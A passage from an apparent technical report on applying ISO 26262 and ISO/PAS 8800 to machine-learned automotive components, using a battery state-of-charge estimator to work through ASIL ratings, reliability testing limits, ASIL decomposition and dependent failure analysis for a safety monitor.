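In the second round, one group thought the collision needed no ASIL, while two others rated it ASIL C. All three had rated its severity S3, so they differed only on exposure and controllability. The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but exposure ratings for the collision varied more than severity or controllability ratings. Disagreement about controllability increased after the researchers introduced the rules, and participants said the rules left room for interpretation.

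Even the agreement in the last round was partly luck. One group rated the unintended braking S2 and the other two rated it S1, but all three arrived at ASIL A. Since the class depends on the sum of the severity, exposure and controllability ratings, the first group must have offset its higher severity with a lower exposure or controllability rating. An assessor who compares only the final classes would miss the disagreement.

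The workshop had only three groups and two events, so it cannot show how often experts disagree in real projects. The pod had no driver, which makes controllability unusually hard to judge, and participants complained that they knew too little about it. A carmaker's team has more time and information and may well be more consistent. Unlike the workshop participants, it also has a motive to choose lower ratings. Khastgir and colleagues point out that a higher ASIL makes development more expensive, so the industry tends to push ratings down.

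The three teams in the battery study identified substantially the same four vehicle hazards: overheating, release of gas or chemicals, electric shock and unexpected slowing. They differed over the events that could lead to these hazards, as they did with the high reading. Experienced engineers may therefore agree more readily on how a battery can harm people than on how to rate each event.

Experiments can replace some of this judgement. *Confidence and Reliability in Driving Simulator Based Expert Reviews of ADAS Controllability* describes a study of controllability ratings that compared the judgements of 15 experts with those of 49 ordinary drivers in seven simulated scenarios of partly automated driving. A carmaker could use a similar set-up to see whether drivers cope when an electric car loses drive on a motorway, but it could hardly do the same for a fire at night.

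An assessor should ask for the reasoning behind each rating for the estimator and work out which single change would raise the ASIL. For overcharging, that change is raising severity from S2 to S3. If the carmaker has no data on how often people survive fires caused by overcharging, it should choose S3, because NHTSA notes that ISO 26262 recommends a conservative assessment where data are lacking.

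### An ASIL contains no error rate

An ASIL determines which methods ISO 26262 recommends. For example, Khastgir and colleagues show that for software unit tests, the 2011 edition recommends comparing a design model with the code at ASIL A and B, and highly recommends it at C and D. ISO 26262 sets numerical limits only for random hardware failures, so an ASIL does not specify how often software or a trained model may be wrong.

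Werling and colleagues explain that the general standard IEC 61508 links each of its integrity levels to a range of permitted failure rates. Level 3, for example, corresponds to between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. ISO 26262 instead determines the class directly from the three ratings, without calculating a rate.

They show the difference with a simplified example. A stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane, which happens once every 50 operating hours. If the automated car does not react, it always hits the vehicle, and one such collision in ten is fatal. The developers are prepared to accept one death from this cause in a billion hours. The highest acceptable probability that the car fails to react is then

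10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one failure in two million encounters.

Under ISO 26262, the same event is rated S3, E2 and C3, which gives ASIL B. A mid-level ASIL can therefore come with a very strict limit on the error rate, and nobody could work out that limit from the ASIL alone.

This gap matters less for ordinary software, because engineers have long experience of which methods keep programming mistakes rare. ISO/PAS 8800 offers no equivalent for trained models and, according to Werling and colleagues, does not vary its methods with the integrity level. The ASIL C that the carmaker passes down to the estimator therefore determines how rigorously the scaling code must be developed, but there is no standard list of the extra steps a developer must take for a network at ASIL C rather than ASIL A.

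### When errors cluster in rare conditions

Werling and colleagues describe the risk from a continuing situation as a product:

rate of injury = share of time in the situation × rate of malfunction in that situation × chance that nobody prevents the accident × chance of injury

Exposure, controllability and severity represent the first, third and fourth terms. The ASIL then determines how hard the developers must work to keep the second term low. This division makes sense if the malfunction is about equally likely in every situation, as with a broken wire. A learned model, however, is most likely to err in conditions that its training data hardly covered, which are often also rare on the road.

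Suppose the estimator produces dangerously low readings at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour when old cells charge in the cold, which accounts for 1 per cent of operating hours. In the other 99 per cent, the rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The average contributions are:

- **Rare condition:** 0.01 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ per hour
- **All other conditions:** 0.99 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 10⁻⁷ per hour

About 99 per cent of the dangerous readings come from 1 per cent of the hours. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each operate for 500 hours a year, about 500 dangerous readings a year would occur in the rare condition and five in all the others.

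Suppose an analyst lists "charging old cells in the cold" as a separate situation. If it takes up slightly less than 1 per cent of operating time, its exposure is E2. With S2 and C3 the sum is 7, so this event is ASIL A, while charging in ordinary conditions remains ASIL C. The analyst would then be rating cold charging of old cells, which causes nearly all the errors, two levels below ordinary charging, which causes hardly any.

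The analyst should not have included the cold or the age of the cells in the situation. Werling and colleagues include only conditions that affect the consequences of a malfunction, and leave out those that only make it more likely. If a house catches fire, the harm to the family is the same whether or not cold cells caused the low reading. The correct situation is unattended charging, which has exposure E4 and gives ASIL C.

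This rule protects the estimator in most cases, but some conditions affect both the error and its consequences. Werling and colleagues give the example of rain, which shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. Treating the two effects as independent can underestimate the risk. Similarly, a very hot battery is closer to thermal runaway and may also give the network unfamiliar inputs. The analyst then has a good reason to list hot weather separately, which lowers the exposure because such weather is rare.

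Werling and colleagues suggest cautious estimates for such cases, or dividing the scenario into smaller ones. Under ISO 26262, dividing a scenario can lower its ASIL even though the car has not changed. If unattended charging takes up 20 per cent of operating time and an analyst divides it into four temperature bands of 5 per cent each, every band is rated E3 and the ASIL falls from C to B. An assessor should recombine such bands before accepting the rating.

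Defenders of the ASIL can reply that it is not meant to find the conditions in which a model fails. Severity and controllability describe what happens after the error, so they still show that overcharging in a garage deserves more attention than overcharging in the street. ISO 21448 covers triggering conditions separately, without ASILs. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system. A violent steering error is ASIL D, and a simple limit on steering force prevents it. A gentle drift out of the lane is usually QM because the driver can correct it. For that drift, the developers use ISO 21448 to set an acceptable rate, such as one failure in 1,000 hours, and test the car against it.

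This reply is sound for ranking hazards. It helps less with the battery estimator, which falls outside ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 applies instead, but Werling and colleagues point out that the standard assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. The hazard analysis gives the estimator only a rating of ASIL C, so the carmaker has to set the target error rate itself.

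The carmaker should set that target for each condition as well as on average. In the fleet above, preventing unattended charging of old cells in the cold would cut dangerous readings from about 505 a year to five, but the hazard would still be ASIL C.

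## Turning an ASIL into requirements that can be tested

The hazard analysis gives the battery estimator an ASIL C requirement that, while the car is charging, the estimate must not be below the true state of charge by more than a given margin. Before training or testing a network against this requirement, the project team must set the margin, list the conditions in which it applies and decide how often the network may exceed it. ISO/PAS 8800 has a procedure for working these out, but each project team has to supply the numbers and justify them.

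### What the developers have to write down

According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the inputs that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends for this work include the safety requirements passed down from the vehicle level, the functional requirements, the input space definition, the safety properties an AI system needs, the safety analyses, and any functional insufficiencies found in operation.

Hawkins explains that the work produces three documents. The input space definition covers the inputs the AI system must handle, and the AI safety requirements specify what it must do with them. The third document lists the system's known insufficiencies and the inputs for which they occur. For the battery, one entry might be that the estimate can be 12 points too low when aged cells charge below freezing. This list goes to the developers of the surrounding system.

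Each AI safety requirement must trace to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario, or address a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. For example, a limit on the estimator's error during charging traces to the overcharging hazard, while a requirement to cope with aged cells addresses a cause of error. The developers must also justify that the refined requirements are enough to achieve the original ones or to prevent or mitigate the insufficiencies. An assessor can check the traces quickly, but the justification takes longer because a correctly traced requirement can still contain the wrong number.

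### From missed signs to missed frames

Hawkins's traffic-sign detector, a network that looks for signs in images from an automated car's camera, shows how such numbers arise. An analysis under ISO 26262 first sets a limit on how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins does not give a figure for this limit, and an ASIL cannot supply one. To justify a figure, the carmaker would need to know how often a missed sign leads to a collision and how many such collisions it would accept.

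The next step is to convert the allowed misses per mile into a probability of missing each sign. If the carmaker allows one miss per 1,000 miles and the car passes 200 stop signs in that distance, the detector can miss at most one sign in 200. This conversion depends on how many stop signs the roads have. In a district with 1,000 stop signs per 1,000 miles, the same detector would miss five over that distance.

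The camera sees each sign in many successive frames, so the system architect then works out how many detections the car's decision-making software needs and how far from the sign the first ones must occur. That distance depends on the car's top speed and its worst braking performance. The first safety requirement for the network is therefore that it must detect stop signs on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95 per cent of frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. An assessor can check the 80 metres by calculating stopping distance. A car that brakes at once, at a gentle 3 metres per second squared, can stop within 80 metres from about 79 kilometres per hour. Faster roads would require a longer distance.

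The 95 per cent is much harder to justify, because it does not determine how many signs the car will miss. Suppose the car overlooks a sign only if the network misses it in ten successive frames. The answer then depends on whether the misses are independent:

| How the 5 per cent of misses occur | Chance of missing all ten frames | Missed signs per 1,000 miles, with 200 signs |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
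| 1 per cent of signs always missed, the rest missed in 4 per cent of frames | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| The same signs missed in every frame | 1 in 20 | 10 |

All three detectors meet the 95 per cent requirement, but only the first would satisfy a carmaker that allows one missed sign per 1,000 miles. Independence between frames is also the least realistic assumption, because frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, and a branch that hides the sign in one will usually hide it in the next.

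Counting frames also gives too much weight to easy ones. At 50 kilometres per hour and ten frames a second, a car covers the last 80 metres to a sign in about 58 frames. If it then queues at the sign for a minute, it records another 600 frames at close range. The network could miss the first 32 frames of the approach, first detect the sign only 36 metres away and still detect it in 95 per cent of all frames. A gentle stop from that speed takes 32 metres, so the car would have almost no time to react.

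The requirement would be better written per sign, with signs as the unit counted in the test. By a stated distance from each sign, the network must have detected it in enough frames for the car to stop, and it may fail to do so for no more than one sign in 200.

### From three requirements to one score

Hawkins adds two more safety requirements. One is that the network must place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The other limits false detections, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. Where no sign exists, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that the network must be right in more than 99 per cent of such frames, or that it may report false signs as long as its confidence stays at or below 99 per cent. Even the stricter reading allows almost one false detection in 100 frames, or one every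 ten seconds at ten frames a second, so the decision-making software has to filter them out.

The developers then replace all three with a score they can use in training and testing. The network draws a box around each sign it finds and assigns the box a confidence. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the network finds. If the developers accept boxes with lower confidence, recall rises but precision usually falls. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision is the mean of this area over all object types. Hawkins requires a value of at least 0.90 for stop signs.

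An average precision of 0.90 does not guarantee detection in 95 per cent of frames. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of the signs in the test images with no false alarms and never finds the rest. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90 and zero beyond that, so its average precision is 0.90. It passes, but it misses signs in twice as many frames as the first safety requirement allows, unless the missed signs are more than 80 metres away.

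The score is also poorly suited to checking position. It counts a box as correct if its overlap with the true box, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover, reaches a minimum, commonly 0.5. A box that is 10 per cent too wide and too high has an overlap of 1 ÷ 1.21 = 0.83, so it passes. If the car judged distance from the size of the box, this error would put a sign 10 metres away 0.9 metres too close, which is within the 1.2-metre limit, but a sign 80 metres away about 7 metres too close, which is not.

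Hawkins says the developers must justify the threshold, and suggests showing that any overlap poor enough to fail the score also violates the 1.2-metre limit. That would prove only that the score is no stricter than necessary. An assessor needs proof of the converse, that any detector that violates the limit also fails the score. The simplest solution is to use the score only to compare models during development, and to test the chosen model directly against all three safety requirements.

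A further requirement is that the model meet the score in rain, fog, glare and varying ambient light, and on signs that are damaged or partly hidden. Hawkins's chosen model kept its score of 0.90 in artificially altered images up to a haze level of 0.5. The developers still have to establish what density of real fog corresponds to that level. If "high" fog is denser than that, they must add it to the list of known insufficiencies.

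### Requirements for the battery estimator

The battery estimator's error margin should be based on the cells and controller it is used with. Suppose tests show that the cells heat up dangerously when charged to 110 per cent of capacity or more, and the controller stops charging when the estimate reaches 100 per cent. If the engineers reserve five of those ten percentage points for slow switches and errors in the assumed capacity, five remain for errors in the estimate.

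The margin must also cover the charge added between estimates. Skoglund and colleagues' network produces one estimate from every 300 readings, so a car that takes a reading every second gets a new estimate every five minutes. A fast charger that can fill the battery in an hour adds more than eight points in those five minutes, so even a perfect estimate would be too low by more than the five-point margin before the next one arrived. During a ten-hour charge at home, the battery gains less than one point between estimates. The developers could run the network every second on the latest 300 readings, or count the charge that flows into the battery between estimates.

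Skoglund and colleagues treat the estimator as a sensor and apply the typical sensor failure modes from ISO 26262 to it. Each failure mode can become a requirement. The figures here are illustrative:

| Failure mode | Requirement during charging |
|---|---|
| Offset | The latest available estimate is never more than 5 points below the true state of charge |
| Stuck at a plausible value | Over any hour, the estimate rises by at least half as much as the counted charge |
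| Oscillation | The change between successive estimates differs from the counted charge by no more than 3 points |
| Out of range | The AI system issues no estimate below 0 or above 100, and none from readings outside the training range |

The offset requirement is the one that prevents overcharging. To test it, the developers need an accurate laboratory measurement of the true state of charge. They can check the other three requirements in any car, because the car already measures current.

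The conditions should cover everything the carmaker will allow, such as a named type of cell between 0 and 45 °C, with at least 70 per cent of its original capacity, and any steady charging current up to the charger's maximum. The requirements must hold under each combination of these conditions, not just on average. A developer who adopted Skoglund and colleagues' network would start with a long list of known insufficiencies. The first would be steady charging, because the network's training data contain only discharge cycles.

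The last part is how often the estimator may violate the offset requirement. A learned network will occasionally be wrong by more than five points, so no test can confirm a requirement of zero violations. The developers need a maximum rate of violations per hour of charging and a confidence level, such as 95 per cent, at which they must demonstrate that the estimator stays within that rate.

### The ASIL D figure of 10⁻⁸ per hour

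For ASIL D, the hardware part of ISO 26262 limits random hardware failures to 10⁻⁸ per hour, as Werling and colleagues note. Engineers can check a design against this limit by looking up the failure rates of its components and combining them in a fault tree, a diagram of how individual failures lead to a dangerous one. Such a limit can apply to the processor that runs the battery network, but not to errors in the network's estimates, because ISO 26262 sets no failure rate for software.

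In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA point out that software faults are present from the start, rather than caused by wear or breakage, and that the answer for any given input is either correct or incorrect. Failures look random only because the inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. A program therefore has a failure rate only for a particular pattern of use, and the same is true of a trained network.

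Werling and colleagues add that there is no broadly accepted way to validate software reliability statistically, so ISO 26262 relies on development methods instead. The general standard IEC 61508 gives statistics a larger role. Daniels and Tudor (2022) report in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that it recommends probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it for validating software at the highest integrity level. It also describes very high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way.

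### How long a failure-free test must run

A rate still has to be tested if a carmaker chooses to set one. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour and its failures are independent. Butler and Finelli's model gives the chance of at least one failure in n hours as 1 − e^(−λn), so the chance of no failures is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a failure-free test, set this chance to 5 per cent:

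e^(−λn) = 0.05

λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3 ÷ n

A test of n hours with no failures shows with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n per hour. This means that if the true rate were higher, the system would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test without a failure. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

The same rule applies to separate trials. To show that a detector misses at most one stop sign in 200, the developers must test it on about 600 different signs without a miss. Six hundred frames of the same sign would count as little more than one trial.

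An assessor should check which formula a developer has used to estimate a failure rate. Werling and colleagues add one to the number of failures and divide by the hours, so 2,000 hours of lane-keeping without a failure give 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. This is an average over the failure rates that are plausible given the data. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is three times as high, at 1.5 × 10⁻³ per hour.

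Showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour would take 300 million hours without a failure. A hundred test cars, each running ten hours a day, would need more than 800 years.

A new ISO project on AI safety in cars, led jointly by Chinese and US experts, starts from a much higher permitted failure rate. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) quotes Li Bo of China's automotive standards research institute as saying that automated driving may have at most one failure per 10,000 operating hours, and that the standard must divide this figure among AI subsystems in different scenarios. Confirming the whole figure would take 30,000 failure-free hours, or 30 days with the same hundred cars. Each subsystem's share would be smaller and so take longer to confirm.

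The two figures differ by a factor of 10,000, but they count different things, so the ratio does not measure relative safety. A "failure" in automated driving could be anything from an unnecessary stop to a fatal crash. Werling and colleagues assume, for an invented example, that human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours. A system that failed once in 10,000 hours could match that rate only if no more than one failure in about 670 caused such an injury. The new standard will therefore have to define what counts as a failure before its number can serve as a safety target.

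### What testing cannot show

Butler and Finelli call failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability" and argue that testing cannot establish them. Their example is a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies would still take 114 years. They place one failure per 10,000 hours in a moderate range, where testing is feasible.

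Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the problem. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time then expected before the next failure, and after 130 failures the ratio had risen to 70. Faults that cause frequent failures are found and fixed early, and the remaining ones take ever longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

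Each repair also weakens the earlier evidence, because it may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. The problem is worse for a neural network, because retraining it to correct one error can change its outputs for all inputs.

The tests must also represent actual use. Thirty thousand hours on dry motorways provide little evidence about performance in snow, and 3/n assumes a constant failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini accept that developers can combine test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, but conclude that this only modestly raises the level of reliability developers can validate. Strict targets can still be reasonable. They calculate that even with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such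 a failure in 30 years.

### A framework that starts from the risk to people

Werling and colleagues' main objection to ISO/PAS 8800 is that it takes the AI component's targets as given, even though developers must derive them before any of these tests. They argue that the other standards do not explain how to do this for a car that drives itself while nobody watches the road. ISO 21448 calls for developers to break down the acceptable risk but is vague about how. ISO 26262 calls for them to resolve every error they find, which is impossible for a perception system that will always make some mistakes.

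Their own method, the Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving, comes from the development of BMW's traffic-jam system. It starts by requiring the car to injure people less often than human drivers do in the same conditions, by a chosen safety factor. The developers divide this injury limit among hazardous scenarios and calculate how often the system may fail in each one. For the vehicle that partly blocks the lane, this allowed one failure in two million encounters.

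By their estimate, testing the whole system to this level would take about two million encounters without a failure, and by the 3/n rule six million. The developers therefore use three channels, based on camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and the car brakes if at least two of them call for it. In a simpler example, the three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. Adding one to each count and two to the number of trials gives estimated miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors fail together is about

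(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) ÷ 1002² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Testing the three sensors as a single unit would take about 100,000 encounters to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as many. But the saving depends on independent failures, as it did with the ten camera frames. If one pedestrian in 1,000 is invisible to two sensors for the same reason, the chance of failure is at least 10⁻³. Butler and Finelli similarly objected that experiments cannot confirm that separately written versions of the same software fail independently at such low rates.

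Werling and colleagues' calculation accounts for causes of failure that redundant channels can share. Experts list factors that might affect each sensor, and the developers test them in planned experiments. In a demonstration with simulated data, 100 runs that changed one factor at a time missed the effect of the other vehicle's angle, while 96 runs that covered every combination of four factors found both that effect and its interaction with speed. For the battery, changing one factor at a time could miss an error that occurs only when cells are both old and cold.

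The developers then link the factors, the sensor errors and the resulting injuries in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity has a probability that depends on the ones leading to it. They draw many random cases from the network and count the injuries. In the example of the blocked lane, 100,000 cases gave 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, about seven times the limit for all scenarios together. An analysis found that the car's speed contributed most, so the developers limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. More precise braking would have made little difference.

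This method gives an assessor a calculation that ISO/PAS 8800 lacks, from an acceptable number of injuries down to each sensor's error. But its result is only as good as the list of scenarios, and Werling and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee a complete list. The calculation also leaves out programming mistakes, which they handle with ISO 26262's ordinary methods. They also simplified the numbers in their examples, so the paper explains the method without establishing how safe BMW's system is.

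A carmaker could use a simpler version for the battery. Suppose it accepts one severe injury from overcharging in a billion operating hours. Cars spend half of those hours charging unattended, one dangerously low reading in ten leads to a fire, and one such fire in ten severely injures someone. The highest acceptable rate of dangerously low readings is then

10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of unattended charging.

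Demonstrating this rate with 95 per cent confidence takes 15 million hours of charging without such a reading. At 12 estimates an hour, that is 180 million estimates, which a computer could process in about two days at a millisecond each. Obtaining the recordings is harder. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each charged for two hours a day would collect enough in 75 days, but ordinary cars do not measure the true state of charge, so nobody could tell which estimates were wrong. Laboratory cells can provide the true values, but not for millions of hours in every condition. Unless the carmaker can justify a much higher limit, it will have to rely less on the network for protection against overcharging.

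## Using a monitor and independent elements to reduce what the model must guarantee

A carmaker can rely less on the battery network by giving a second element the same safety requirement. If either element could prevent overcharging alone, and the two are unlikely to fail together, ISO 26262 allows developers to build one or both to a lower ASIL. The standard calls this decomposition. The second element could be a simple check on cell voltage and temperature, whose code engineers can analyse line by line.

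### The permitted splits

ISO defines decomposition as the allocation of redundant safety requirements to sufficiently independent elements to reduce the ASIL of those requirements. According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), "redundant" means that each of the new requirements must achieve the safety goal independently, so two elements that each prevent half of the accidents do not qualify.

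No Magic, a maker of engineering software, lists the valid combinations in its product manual:

| Original ASIL | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter before the brackets is the class to which developers build the element, and the letter inside is the ASIL of the original requirement. If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, the two new classes add up to the original. Developers may split a requirement again, for example B(D) into A(D) + A(D).

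An ASIL doesn't specify an error rate, so nobody can calculate from the standard whether two ASIL B elements are as safe as one ASIL D element. The argument that they are depends on the two elements being independent. Werling and colleagues suggest that a revised or new standard could make this calculation possible by linking ASILs to failure probabilities.

The bracketed letter matters because some requirements still apply at the original ASIL. ISO excludes confirmation measures from the reduction, so the assessor of a B(D) element must have the independence from its developers required for ASIL D. Decomposition also leaves the requirements on random hardware failures unchanged. FS Micro's *Article #56*, a Japanese blog post on functional safety, discusses a microcontroller with a QM(D) requirement. The microcontroller needs no ASIL for systematic faults but must still meet the ASIL D targets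 for random hardware failures. A carmaker that classed the battery network as QM(C) would therefore still have to include the processor that runs it in the ASIL C hardware analysis.

### Independence and freedom from interference

Elements can fail together in two ways. In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes another to fail, such as when the network's software overwrites the memory that holds the monitor's voltage limit. In a common cause failure, a single event or root cause makes both fail directly, such as when a faulty voltage sensor gives both the network and the monitor wrong readings.

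Freedom from interference means that no cascading failure between elements can violate a safety requirement. Elements are independent only if neither cascading failures nor common cause failures lead to a violation of a safety goal, as the safety consultancy exida explains in *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*. ISO 26262 also uses "independence" for the organisational separation of people, which matters when a carmaker chooses an assessor. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* lists both meanings.

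Freedom from interference is enough when elements with different jobs share a processor. For example, the software that draws the car's range display could run beside the monitor if it cannot disturb the monitor's memory or timing. But decomposition needs full independence. If the developers cannot show independence, each redundant requirement keeps the original ASIL, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*. Adding a second element would then not reduce what the network must guarantee.

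### Analysing dependent failures step by step

Developers test a claim of independence with a dependent failure analysis. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* describes its aim as finding single events or causes that could defeat the required independence or freedom from interference and violate a safety requirement. A guide from the German car industry association, VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), divides a closely related method, common cause analysis, into six steps. For the battery estimator, they could run as follows:

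1. **Describe the elements and their connections.** Suppose the network and the monitor run on one processor and receive their voltage readings from the same measuring circuit.
2. **Search for common causes** in the electronics, the software, the development process and the tools. The measuring circuit compares each cell's voltage with an internal reference voltage, so both elements depend on that reference.
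3. **Work through specific failures.** If the reference drifts 3 per cent too high, every reading is too low by the same factor. A cell at 4.30 volts reads as 4.30 ÷ 1.03 = 4.17 volts.
4. **Assess the effects.** A monitor that should stop charging at 4.20 volts does nothing. The network receives the same low voltage and will probably underestimate the charge, so both fail in the dangerous direction.
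5. **Check the existing protection.** Comparing the two elements' voltage readings would not help, because they agree.
6. **Decide on changes.** The monitor could have its own measuring circuit with its own reference.

ISO's vocabulary gives a similar example, in which a system compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both drift together, the difference stays below 5 °C and the system does not detect the fault.

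The second step depends on whether the analysts think of the right causes, so a checklist is useful. The open-source vehicle software project Eclipse S-CORE publishes one in *DFA failure initiators*. It covers shared resources, shared inputs, communication between elements, unintended effects such as one program using up another's computing time, and causes in development. Applied to the battery, it could produce these further findings:

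| Shared cause | Effect | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature sensor stuck at 25 °C | The monitor cannot detect overheating, and the network treats cold cells as warm | A separate temperature sensor for the monitor |
| Processor time | The network's calculations delay the monitor's check | Reserved time for the monitor, or a second processor |
| Memory | The network's software overwrites the monitor's voltage limit | Memory protection |
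| Configuration data | An entry for the wrong type of cell gives both elements the wrong voltage range | Separately stored limits, checked against the installed cells |
| Developers | One team misreads the cell's data sheet and builds the mistake into both elements | Separate teams, and tests on real cells |

Memory protection and reserved processor time prevent cascading failures. A developer who used only these two measures could claim freedom from interference, but the stuck temperature sensor, the wrong configuration and the misread data sheet would still invalidate the decomposition.

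Under Eclipse S-CORE's *Safety Analysis Guidelines* (2025), the analysis is finished when every applicable cause has a sufficient remedy and the analysts have recorded why the others do not apply. An assessor should read those reasons closely. In an example from the project's related failure mode analysis, the analysts dismiss an unintended message because the component is "ASIL B developed, non complex and sufficiently tested". Developers could make that argument for the monitor, but hardly for the network. VDA also warns that the search for causes is partly subjective unless all the dependencies are documented, and that an analysis of the static design can miss causes that arise only at runtime.

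### What the battery monitor can take over

In the design by Skoglund and colleagues, the monitor can block the network's estimate, so developers can give the monitor the strictest requirements. Skoglund and colleagues add that the monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the network. Otherwise, the network keeps some of the safety requirements.

If the battery monitor met this condition for overcharging, the carmaker could build the monitor to C(C) and class the network as QM(C). If better evidence on battery fires raised the hazard to ASIL D, the monitor would be D(D) and the network QM(D). In either case, the monitor would have to detect every dangerously low reading and stop charging before the cells were harmed.

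A monitor's detection rate greatly overstates its value if the monitor has a gap. Suppose it catches every dangerous reading except those taken below freezing. The network is then the only protection in the cold, so the developers have to build all of it to ASIL C. The carmaker would do better to close the gap, for example by preventing charging below freezing.

Skoglund and colleagues describe their monitor as handling only some of the failure modes, and they divide the standard's usual measures for sensors between the monitor and the network. For the network, they call for evidence about detecting stuck or oscillating outputs, detecting offset errors with test patterns, and responding to out-of-range inputs. The network therefore keeps part of the safety duty. They leave evaluating the monitor's effectiveness to future work, so an assessor cannot yet use the design as evidence for a split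 into C(C) and QM(C).

The battery can also keep charging after the monitor blocks the estimate, for example if the last estimate was 80 per cent and the controller keeps using it. The controller must treat a missing estimate as a command to stop, and that part of its software then needs the monitor's ASIL. Alternatively, the monitor could open the charging switch itself, which would leave fewer elements to assess.

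### Errors the monitor cannot detect

A voltage monitor works only where voltage indicates charge. Suppose its readings are accurate to 5 millivolts. That error corresponds to less than one percentage point of charge in a cell whose resting voltage rises by 8 millivolts per point, but to 20 points in a cell whose voltage rises by only a quarter of a millivolt per point. Lithium iron phosphate cells, which many cheaper electric cars use, have a nearly flat voltage over much of their charge range.

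Despite the flat voltage, a fixed limit can still prevent overcharging, because the voltage of these cells climbs steeply as they approach full charge. The monitor must measure every cell, however, because the weakest cell in a series fills first and can pass its limit while the average voltage still looks normal.

High readings are harder to catch because the voltage of such a cell stays almost level as the battery empties, then drops sharply near the end. If the true charge is 20 per cent and the network estimates 50, a voltage check may detect the error only shortly before the car loses power. The high reading can contribute to a sudden loss of drive, which the NHTSA team rated ASIL C. A monitor that protects perfectly against overcharging would therefore still leave the network with an ASIL C requirement, unless another element, such as a gradual power limit, makes a high reading harmless.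 The assessor should ask how the safety requirement for each hazard is split between the network and the other elements.

The charging current complicates the choice of limit because it raises the measured voltage above the resting voltage. In a cell with a resistance of 2 milliohms, 50 amperes add 0.1 volts. A limit of 4.20 volts then stops a fast charge when the resting voltage is only 4.10, and drivers will complain that the battery never fills. If the engineers raise the limit to 4.30 volts, a slow charge at 5 amperes, which adds only 0.01 volts, can take the cell to a resting voltage of 4.29. A monitor that corrects for the current avoids this trade-off, but it shares the current sensor with the network.

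Charging can damage a cell even when its voltage stays within the limit. If the controller also uses the estimate to choose the charging current, an estimate that is too low can lead it to send a high current into a cold, nearly full cell. This can deposit metallic lithium inside the cell and eventually cause a short circuit. The temperature check offers limited protection because it reacts only once the cell has warmed up. The monitor would therefore need its own current limit for each temperature.

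The most obvious weakness of the proposed design is still that the network and the monitor share voltage and temperature sensors. In Skoglund and colleagues' fault-injection experiment, faults in the voltage input, which the monitor also depends on, disturbed the network's estimates most.

### When stopping is itself a hazard

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that the standard is written mainly for functions that can safely switch off after a fault, on the tacit assumption that this leaves the vehicle in a safe state. That is true of a car charging in a garage, but not of one that loses propulsion on a motorway.

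The monitor should therefore stop charging while the car is parked, but do no more than block energy recovery while the car is moving. If the monitor can also disconnect the battery, it has a second safety requirement, which is not to do so at speed without good reason. That requirement has the same ASIL C rating as loss of drive, and the network cannot share it because the network cannot reconnect the battery.

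False alarms matter for the same reason. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each run 500 hours a year, a monitor that intervenes wrongly once every 10,000 hours would cause 5,000 false interventions a year. If these only interrupt charging, they will annoy drivers and perhaps create pressure to loosen the limit. If some stop cars in fast traffic, the monitor may cause more harm than the network would have. An assessor should ask for the false alarm rate along with the detection rate.

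### FAME, a monitor for a pedestrian detector

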